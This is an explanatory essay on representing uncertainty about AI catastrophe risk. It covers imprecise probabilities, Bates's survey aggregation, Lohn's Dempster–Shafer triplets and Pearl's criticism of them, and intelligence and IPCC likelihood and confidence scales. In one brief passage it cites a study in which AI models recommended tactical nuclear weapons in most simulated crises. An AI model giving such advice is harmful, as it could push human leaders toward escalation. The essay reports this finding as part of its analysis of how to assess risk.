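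One reply is to keep unreliable probabilities out of the set. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a version by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that attaches a degree of reliability to each probability and considers only those that are reliable enough. This would prevent one eccentric model from determining policy. But the analyst would have to choose the reliability threshold, and she has no more data for that than for weighting her models.

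Another reply is that a catastrophe calls for special caution. That seems right, but she can allow for it by raising the loss she assigns to the catastrophe above 100. She doesn't also need to act as though its probability were the highest she can imagine.

### Two bets that together cannot lose

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences, because otherwise there is no good rule for how they should act. His main example is two bets on the same claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The person is told about both bets in advance, is offered one right after the other, and does not change their opinion about rain in between.

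| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Suppose someone is offered two bets in turn. Bet A wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If she gives rain a single probability, she will accept A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. If she instead gives a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. A permissive rule lets her refuse any bet with a negative expected value somewhere in her range, so she may refuse both and miss the certain $5.

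Elga considers and rejects the *midpoint rule*, under which a forecaster whose range for rain is 10% to 80% would bet as if her credence were 45%. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is oddly precise if her evidence is too vague to fix a probability. More seriously, the rule can guarantee a loss. Suppose three candidates are standing in an election and she knows nothing about them, so her range for each is 0 to 100%. Under the midpoint rule, she would value a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins at 50 cents. She would pay $1.50 for all three tickets, collect $1, and lose 50 cents whoever won.

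Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the worst-case rule does better than he first thought. If the person looks ahead, she sees that she would refuse B after refusing A, but would accept B after accepting A, because B would turn a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. The rule therefore tells her to accept both. She would still refuse both if she considered each bet on its own, so a government that follows the rule should assess related policies together.

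*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets, and they point out that Elga's argument would also rule out goods that nobody can rank against each other. Sets of probabilities may therefore still describe what people can reasonably believe, but anyone who refuses both bets ends up with $5 less than someone who accepts both.

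Sarah Moss, another philosopher, suggested that people with imprecise credences should identify with a single precise credence when they have to act. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz takes this to mean accepting a claim about probabilities for the decision, which is different from believing it. The analyst could report 2% to 20% as her opinion and recommend 11% as a planning figure. A government that used 11% for every related decision would never refuse both of Elga's bets. It would still have to explain why it chose 11% and not 3.8%, but would not have to claim that the evidence supported either figure.

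### Learning that widens a range or fails to narrow it

When someone with a set of probabilities learns something, they update each member of the set by Bayes' rule. This sometimes widens the range, which philosophers call *dilation*. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The friend also paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Heads is now exactly as probable as the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The range for heads also widens to 0 to 100% if the denial faces up.

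White thinks this shows something wrong with sets of probabilities, since the result of the toss seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. The reply is that the result is relevant to anyone with an opinion about the claim. Someone who is sure the claim is true learns that the coin landed heads, and someone who is sure it's false learns that the coin landed tails. They were right to agree before the toss and to disagree afterwards, and the set contains both of their opinions.

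News about AI could have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a company's new model finds many unknown security flaws, which alarms one observer and reassures another. Suppose a forecaster's set includes both views, and under each, catastrophe has a 10% chance and the model's release has a 50% chance. Under one view, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15% if the company releases the model and falls to 5% if it doesn't. Under the other, the reverse is true. Her probability of catastrophe is exactly 10% today, but it will widen to a range of 5% to 15% whether or not the company releases the model.

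Dilation is more troubling when it affects decisions. Suppose a bet wins you $15 if White's coin lands heads and loses you $10 if it lands tails. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, its worst case is a loss of $10, so under the worst-case rule you should refuse it. You can foresee this, so you should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Someone with a single credence never has to do so in an ordinary decision of this kind, because she can ignore what she learns.

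The opposite problem is a range so wide that evidence cannot narrow it. If credences in a theory range from 0 to 100%, the two endpoints stay fixed whatever the evidence. The credences in between move, but they still fill the whole range. The analyst has this problem if she allows any weight from 0 to 100% on her pessimistic model. She will keep reporting 2% to 20% unless something refutes one of the models outright or changes what it predicts.

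Walley thought a set representing complete ignorance was of little practical use and that people should choose a slightly narrower one. Suppose the analyst allows only weights from 10% to 90% on the pessimistic model, so her range is 3.8% to 18.2%. If she then finds evidence ten times as probable under the optimistic model, the weights fall to between 1.1% and 47%, and her range falls to between 2.2% and 10.5%. She can now learn from evidence, but only because she excluded the extreme weights, and she would find it hard to say why she chose those limits.

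### Grading a range

The scoring rules from the forecasting tournaments don't work well for ranges. Suppose the analyst gives a range of 2% to 20% and receives the average of the Brier scores of its two ends, where a lower score is better. If the catastrophe happens, she scores 0.80, the average of 0.96 and 0.64. If it doesn't, she scores 0.020, the average of 0.0004 and 0.04. A forecaster who said 11% would score 0.79 or 0.012, which is better either way. The analyst would therefore score better by giving a single number that she doesn't believe. Scoring only the better end would be worse, because anyone who said 0 to 100% would get a perfect score every time.

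Adjusting the formula can't solve the problem. Suppose it gives a range a score of *a* if the event happens and *b* if it doesn't. If √*a* + √*b* is 1 or more, some single number does at least as well on the Brier score in both cases. If the sum is below 1, some people with an exact credence would expect a better score from reporting a range instead. One could instead score every probability in the range separately. But if no catastrophe happens, the analyst's scores will then run from 0.0004 to 0.04. The 11% forecaster's score of 0.012 falls within that range, so neither forecaster is clearly better.

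A range for a measurable quantity is easier to grade than a range of probabilities. Next year's revenue will fall inside or outside a forecaster's range, and a penalty for width can stop her from making the range too wide. A range for the probability of a one-off catastrophe can't be checked this way, because nobody ever observes that probability.

### A distribution over the probability

Unlike a range, a distribution shows which values are more plausible by giving each one a weight. Bates tried this for AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, and reached a headline figure of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, given that somebody builds AGI.

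Bates borrowed a model by Joe Carlsmith that splits the path to catastrophe into steps, all of which have to happen. Bates's version has six steps after the invention of AGI: people have strong incentives to use it, safe systems are harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe, the systems gain access to something powerful, they disempower humanity, and this counts as an existential catastrophe. Bates asked readers of online forums how likely each step was and received 42 responses, 14 of them from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates then used a computer to generate 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers.

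The same survey supports very different headlines.

| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask people directly and average their answers | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Simple mean of the 5,000 mixed forecasts | 9.65% |
| Median of the 5,000 mixed forecasts | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 mixed forecasts | 1.6% |

The median is low because a low answer reduces a product more than a high answer raises it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% reduces the result to 0.8%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. About half of the mixed forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Those few high forecasts pull the simple mean far above the median.

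Bates got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the two forecasts' odds (the square root of their product) and converting the result back to a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For forecasts of 0.1% and 19.9%, this method gives about 1.6%, while the simple mean is 10%. It gives very low forecasts much more influence than a simple mean does. For the analyst's 2% and 20%, it gives 6.7% instead of 11%, which would be enough to reverse a decision that depended on whether the risk was above 10%.

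Bates treats the 5,000 forecasts as descriptions of possible worlds, most of them with a low risk. If these worlds are equally likely, the overall probability is the simple mean of their risks. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% add at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, so it can't be 1.6%. The random mixing didn't lower the mean either, since multiplying the simple means of the six steps gives almost the same figure, 9.7%.

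A reader of the essay illustrated the mistake with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. You win $80 if both coins land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%, and the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so you would wrongly turn down the bet if you used it.

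The case for the geometric mean is stronger when several people forecast the same event. Jaime Sevilla, who usually recommends it, cites two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the simple mean or the median. But he recommends the simple mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as the analyst's two.

Mixing also has the problem of combining one person's optimism with another's pessimism. Another reader imagined Aida, who gives 10% for every step, and Bjorn, who gives 99%. Their own forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers step by step reduces the mean to 2.6%, because most of the mixed forecasts include several of Aida's low answers. If people are optimistic or pessimistic about AI in general, mixing produces forecasts unlike any real person's. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the simple mean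 rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the figure based on odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%.

A low figure may not mean that people are safe. One of the steps is that nobody deliberately orders AI to do something catastrophic, so a respondent who thinks such an order is likely lowers the product. Bates was asking only about AI that escapes control, which excludes deliberate attacks, but the analyst's question about deaths would include them.

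The essay's strongest argument is that the spread matters when people can learn more before they act. Suppose the analyst gives her models equal weight, and research could show which is right before the government decides on the policy that costs 5. Without the research, the government should adopt the policy and lose 5. With the research, it would do nothing if the risk was 2%, for an expected loss of 2, and adopt the policy if the risk was 20%, for a loss of 5. The average is 3.5, so the research is worth up to 1.5. If the risk were known to be exactly 11%, the research would be worth nothing, although the overall probability is the same. But the analyst could calculate this value only by assuming equal weights, and almost any other weights would give a different value.

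## Reporting the evidence for and against separately

When the analyst reports a range of 2% to 20%, she doesn't say whether she has plenty of conflicting evidence or hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that experts report three quantities: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and their ignorance. His method comes from *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists medicine, defence, finance and climate change among the fields that have applied the theory.

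### A die with three unseen sides

In Lohn's main example, a player has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and the other two are blank. The player could ask three different questions about the next roll.

| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | At least one of the six sides has a star | 1/6 |
| How plausible is a star? | Two sides are blank, so at most four have stars | 4/6 |
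| How likely is a star? | One of the three sides she has seen has a star | 1/3 |

*Belief* is the weight of evidence for a claim, here 1/6. *Plausibility* is one minus the weight of evidence against it, here 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is her ignorance. If she looked at the other three sides, the gap would close and both would equal the ordinary probability. The guess of 1/3 needs the extra assumption that the unseen sides resemble the ones she has seen.

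Dempster–Shafer theory can represent ignorance because it lets people assign weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an example in which a system has failed and any of three components could be responsible. An expert gives component A a weight of 0.3 but knows nothing about B or C. Splitting the rest equally would give B and C 0.35 each, which is a very precise claim for someone who knows nothing about them. The expert can instead put 0.7 on "B or C". The Belief in a claim is the total weight on groups of outcomes that guarantee it, and its Plausibility is the total weight on groups that allow it. The claim that B is responsible therefore has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.7.

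A yes-or-no question needs only three weights, which add up to 1. Lohn writes them as a triplet: certain of catastrophe, certain of no catastrophe, and ignorant. The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The analyst could write her range as [0.02, 0.80, 0.18], because both her models put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or more and the probability of no catastrophe at 80% or more, and they differ on the remaining 18%. In these simple cases, Belief and Plausibility are the same as the lower and upper probability.

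Lohn argues that probability handles randomness well but not ignorance, and that the uncertainty in AI risk is mostly ignorance. In one study he cites, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency doesn't measure how far real leaders would defer to such advice, or how today's conflicts differ from the simulated ones, which resembled the Cold War around 1960. His claim that probability handles ignorance poorly is too broad in general, as the covered coin shows, but it is reasonable for AI.

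### Two more questions for experts

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also to ask how certain they are that it will happen and how certain they are that it won't. These two questions can also be phrased as how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Any certainty the expert doesn't assign to either outcome represents ignorance.

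If an expert says only "20%", a policymaker cannot tell whether the expert's triplet is [0.2, 0, 0.8] or [0.2, 0.8, 0]. In the first case, the expert has some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and much left to learn. In the second, she claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

The wording probably matters, because an expert who is asked "How certain are you that it will happen?" may just repeat her probability. Asking how strong the evidence is would be safer, and Lohn also prefers this. He also suggests measuring ignorance by asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has. The player could answer this about the die because she knows it has six sides, but nobody knows how many facts it would take to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

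### Could sceptics and worriers have the same Belief?

Lohn applies his triplets to two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023: sceptics, whose median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.001, and worried experts, whose median was 0.25. He calculates a probability from a triplet by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, or *C*/(*C* + *N*). Under this formula, the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe despite their different probabilities.

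| | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of none | Ignorant | Plausibility | *C*/(*C* + *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Worriers | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

If these were their real triplets, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know, so they should argue about those two points.

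This is only a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the participants Lohn's questions, and as of May 2026 he had not seen anyone explore Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. The arguments each side gave suggest that their Beliefs differed. Lohn infers that the worriers would have a high certainty of catastrophe and the sceptics a high certainty of no catastrophe. The worriers also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so the groups may have treated ignorance differently too, but nobody can calculate a number from that.

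### One triplet, two probabilities

The formula *C*/(*C* + *N*) does not account for the expert's degree of ignorance. Lohn uses it to convert the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 0.25, even though the expert has almost no evidence either way. Splitting her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.5.

Lohn's formula treats the missing evidence as if it would divide in the same proportions as the evidence the expert has. In a footnote, he says that ignorance in the formula is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, meaning that the expert starts with even odds, but someone who starts at 50% and learns almost nothing should stay near 50%. The proportional split is reasonable for the die, where it gives 1/3 and an even split gives 5/12, but it is much less reasonable when 99.6% of the evidence is missing. If the expert changed her mind about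 a tiny part of the evidence, and her triplet became [0.003, 0.001, 0.996], the formula would raise her probability from 25% to 75%, while an even split would raise it only from 49.9% to 50.1%.

The choice would also affect a decision based on the analyst's triplet, [0.02, 0.80, 0.18]. The formula gives 2.4% and an even split gives 11%, so a government that would halt development above 10% would halt it under the even split but not under the formula. An even split is no more neutral than the formula, because it has the same fault as the 50% rule for complete ignorance.

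Lohn's example of equal Belief also depends on his formula. If the uncertainty were split evenly, the sceptics could share the worriers' Belief of 0.0005 and reach a probability of 0.001 only with the triplet [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001]. They would have to claim to know almost everything relevant to the question.

### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Lohn shows that their combined Belief depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

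If the remainder is ignorance, each expert is like a witness of doubtful reliability. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt with a weight of 0.8, but the other 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Similarly, the two experts' evidence fails to support a catastrophe only if both are uninformative, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. Their combined Belief is the remaining 0.32, and their combined Plausibility is 1 because neither has evidence against a catastrophe.

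If the remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their weights gives four combinations.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 (contradiction) |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (contradiction) | 0.68 |

The contradictions add up to 0.29. *Dempster's rule* discards them and scales up the other combinations so that they add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe and Plausibility both become 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, because no ignorance remains. Ron Yager proposed an alternative, *Yager's rule*, which treats the contradictions as ignorance. Belief stays at 0.03, and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

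Lohn also considers an analyst who guesses that each expert is only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both certainties by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance, which turns A's triplet of [0.15, 0.85, 0] into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7]. With B's triplet adjusted the same way, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.078 and Yager's gives 0.076. The two rules nearly agree because most of the weight is on ignorance and little of it conflicts.

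All these calculations multiply the experts' weights, which makes sense only if their evidence is independent. Ten experts who were each 15% certain of catastrophe and otherwise ignorant would have a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. If all ten had read the same article and knew nothing else, their combined Belief should stay at 15%, because they would share a single piece of evidence. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and discuss them with one another, so they are probably closer to the second case. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which in its simplest form takes the geometric mean of their weights and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the two experts at 30% reliability, this gives a Belief of 0.052, between their separate figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

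Whether Dempster's 0.042 is reasonable also depends on the experts' starting probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the same figure if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence then lowered A to 15% and B to 20%. Both pieces of evidence count against a catastrophe, so together they lower the probability further than either does alone. But if both experts started at 1% and independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule gives about 81%. A policymaker who hears only "15%" and "20%" cannot tell which calculation to use.

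The analyst should not apply Dempster's rule to her two models. They are rival accounts of the same world, so the probability should lie between 2% and 20%. If she treated them as independent experts with triplets of [0.02, 0.98, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], the combined probability would be about 0.5%, lower than either model gives.

### Two doctors and an unlikely diagnosis

Sentz and Ferson recount a case, found by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, where Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, so Dempster's rule discards the others and assigns the tumour a Belief of 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

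The doctors are partly at fault, because each has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. If both were right to do so, Bayes' rule would also leave only the tumour. But a rule for combining opinions should cope with some overconfidence, and Dempster's can't unless it is allowed for beforehand. Treating each doctor as 99% reliable instead of 100% would reduce Belief in the tumour from 100% to about 1.5%, and give meningitis and concussion about 49% each. Yager's rule avoids the absurd diagnosis without this adjustment, but it assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance, so the patient learns almost nothing.

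The same could happen with AI if experts each had to choose from a list of specific disasters. Strong disagreement may also indicate that the list is incomplete. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended version of the theory can express the fear of events nobody has imagined, while probability is limited to the possibilities a person has in mind. The analyst needs this extension less because her question already covers such events.

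### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability in AI, objects to Belief itself as well as to the rules for combining it. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, which may differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true.

Some people do want to know the chance that a claim can be proved. *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999) gives the example of a school drawing up a timetable. One teacher says there is an 80% chance that she won't be able to teach on Mondays and Thursdays, and a colleague who hates working on Tuesdays asks how likely it is that he will have to. Belief answers his question, because it measures the chance that every workable timetable puts him on a Tuesday. It doesn't measure the chance that he will end up teaching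 then, since the school might put him on a Tuesday even if it had alternatives. A government worried about AI, by contrast, wants to know whether a catastrophe will happen, even if nobody can prove in advance that it will.

Belief can also change for no good reason. In another of Pearl's examples, Peter will toss a fair coin to guess whether Mary's sandwich contains ham or turkey, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns that the filling is ham, one side of the coin guarantees a win, so his Belief rises to 1/2. The same happens if he learns that it is turkey. His chance of winning was 1/2 all along, but if he acted on his Belief, he might pay to learn the filling.

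Another example casts doubt on the gap between Belief and Plausibility as a measure of ignorance. One of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a one-third chance. A guard tells the first prisoner that the second will be spared. If the third prisoner is going to die, the guard had to name the second, but if the first is going to die, he could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The first prisoner's chance of execution could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap is zero even though nobody has learned how the guard chooses. In a single expert's triplet, the gap is the ignorance she reports, but after someone has combined evidence with Dempster's rule, the gap may be small even when much is still unknown.

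In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl reports that all his respondents, including defenders of the theory, acknowledged problems in using the method to guide decisions. According to Pearl, Shafer replied that Dempster's rule was not meant for cases like the prisoners', but Pearl could not find a clear test for when people may use it.

Pearl suggests treating a statement such as "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" as a reason to raise one's existing probability a little. He translates support of strength *p* into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *p*), so 20% support multiplies the odds by 1.25. The combined Belief of 0.32 from Lohn's two experts would multiply them by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. That would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 60%, but a starting probability of 1% to only about 1.5%. Reading 0.32 as the probability of catastrophe, or even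 as its lower limit, could therefore be badly wrong.

### Asking the questions without the arithmetic

Lohn admits that the new quantities are also guesses, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as they are of probabilities. The new quantities might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than whether the expert's claims are true. He also says that the different rules can give strange and widely varying results, which he considers an important shortcoming. He departs from probability mainly to help people think and communicate about risk, rather than to measure it better.

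His questions can do much of this without arithmetic. The analyst could say, when asked for evidence of a coming catastrophe, that she has an argument that human oversight will fail once AI systems pass a certain level of ability, but no observations, because no system has reached that level. She could say, when asked for evidence against it, that developers have repaired dangerous faults so far, but only in less capable systems. A minister who heard both answers would learn that her models disagree about systems nobody has observed, which he could not have learned from "11%" or "2% to 20%". He could then fund tests of whether oversight weakens as systems approach that level.

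The questions could also make debate between experts more productive. If the sceptics and worriers described similar evidence for a catastrophe, they could concentrate on the evidence against it. If the worriers relied on an argument that the sceptics did not accept, the two groups could look for the step they disagreed on. They could do either without assigning weights to the evidence.

Even Pearl thinks the theory offers a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Lohn quotes this to support his case, but Pearl says in the next sentence that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use that richness. Pearl's full view therefore supports asking the questions more than calculating with the answers.

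If experts do give numbers, policymakers need to see the whole triplet. A campaigner could describe [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] as a 99.7% Plausibility of catastrophe, and a company as a 0.1% Belief. Both would be accurate, but Plausibility is high here only because the expert knows so little. Someone who knew nothing about a question would have to give every possible disaster a Plausibility of 100%. Lohn notes that high ignorance may produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy. Such a figure does not show that the danger is more probable than a better-understood one.

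## Likelihood words and confidence levels

Lohn wants experts to report how much evidence they have as well as what they conclude from it. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists already do something similar by stating both *likelihood*, which is how probable they judge an event to be, and *confidence*, which is how well founded they think that judgement is. They take the words for both from fixed lists. An obvious answer for the analyst with two models, "unlikely, with low confidence", would be ambiguous, because "unlikely" covers different probabilities on different lists and "low confidence" can describe several different problems with her evidence.

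### The same word on different scales

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a 1951 warning from Sherman Kent's CIA office that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what that meant. Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

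He proposed five phrases to cover everything between impossibility and certainty. "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. "Chances about even" stood for 50%, "probable" for 75% and "almost certain" for 93%, each with its own margin. On this scale, the analyst's 11% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity would be "almost certainly not".

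Many of Kent's colleagues disliked putting numbers on judgements, and his efforts to do so "did not prevail", according to the CIA's later introduction to his essay. Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, suggests that the lack of agreed numbers left room for misunderstanding, since intelligence staff agreed on roughly what "probable" meant but disagreed about much else.

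Official scales came later. American intelligence agencies use the one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has since amended only in technical ways. The current British scale, the "probability yardstick", appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The government traces it to a version that Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a third scale, set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

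| Directive 203 (US) | Yardstick (UK) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
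| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The American categories meet at their edges. The British ones have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates a 7% chance has to round it to 5% or 10%, and no term on the yardstick covers exactly 50%. The IPCC's categories overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". Calling a 3% chance "unlikely" is therefore correct but less informative than calling it "very unlikely".

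The IPCC scale is the only one on which "unlikely" covers the analyst's whole range of 2% to 20%. An American analyst would call 11% "very unlikely" and a British one would call it "highly unlikely", and both would need a phrase meaning even less likely for 2%. A British minister who read her "unlikely" by the yardstick would think she meant at least 25%, which is more than either of her models gives.

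None of the scales separates very small probabilities well. On the yardstick, "remote chance" covers one in a million, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, and the AI experts' 3%. The American scale stops at 1%. This may not matter much in forecasting whether a minister will resign, but people arguing about AI often disagree about probabilities this small.

### What goes into a confidence level

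British analysts rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low, based on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The UK government also has them write a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

IPCC authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then grade the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. No formula converts the grades into a confidence level, and Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that author teams may assign different levels to the same combination of grades. The two grades also affect what the authors may report.

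| Evidence and agreement | What IPCC authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise just the two grades |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | Just the two grades |

Agreement is a weaker basis for confidence than evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts.

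American agencies have had more trouble defining confidence levels. The National Intelligence University recounts the history in a note written in 2019 (NIU 2024). Intelligence estimates in the early 2000s, including the mistaken October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, stated confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded with a law requiring analysts to express uncertainty properly, and a 2007 version of Directive 203 required them to give a confidence level but did not define the levels. Agencies then wrote their own definitions. All of these gave the most weight to the quality of sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Many intelligence products seemed to use "moderate" by default.

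Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how governments assess uncertainty, divide confidence more usefully into the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. A forecast can rate well on one of these and badly on another.

The analyst has two reasons for low confidence. Her evidence is poor, since nobody has observed the systems on which her models differ, and the 2022 tournament showed that expert opinion varies widely.

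The effect of new information is harder to judge. A decisive test would move her estimate from 11% to either 2% or 20%, but more quiet years would hardly change it. Without a test, her estimate would look as stable as a well-founded one, but only because little useful evidence was arriving. A minister cannot tell from the label "low confidence" whether such a test is coming.

### One sentence or two

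Under Directive 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC sometimes does. In its 2013 report, for example, it wrote that 1983 to 2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, and added "medium confidence" in brackets.

The American rule exists because assessments that mixed likelihood with confidence confused readers. According to NIU, senior officials complained about them. In 2013 the official in charge of integrating intelligence told the people who write national estimates and the president's daily briefing to put the two in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended this to all agencies.

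Readers can mistake a confidence level for a probability. An analyst may think that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but have poor evidence for that judgement. If she writes "We have low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe", she seems to be reporting a low probability. If she writes "We have low confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely", she seems to be giving a warning. She can remove the ambiguity by stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences: "A catastrophe is unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody has observed systems of the relevant kind." A bracketed label can also work, provided that readers know it applies to the judgement and not the event.

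So the two institutions disagree less than they seem to from the rule. American analysts are supposed to explain both the likelihood and their confidence in its basis, and the rule restricts only how they write the two. IPCC authors mostly give one or the other. When they give a probability without a confidence level, the implied confidence is high or very high.

The IPCC is not entirely consistent here. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence should be high or very high before authors assign a likelihood to an event, which seems to conflict with a "likely" at medium confidence. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework unevenly in that assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. It also notes that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010.

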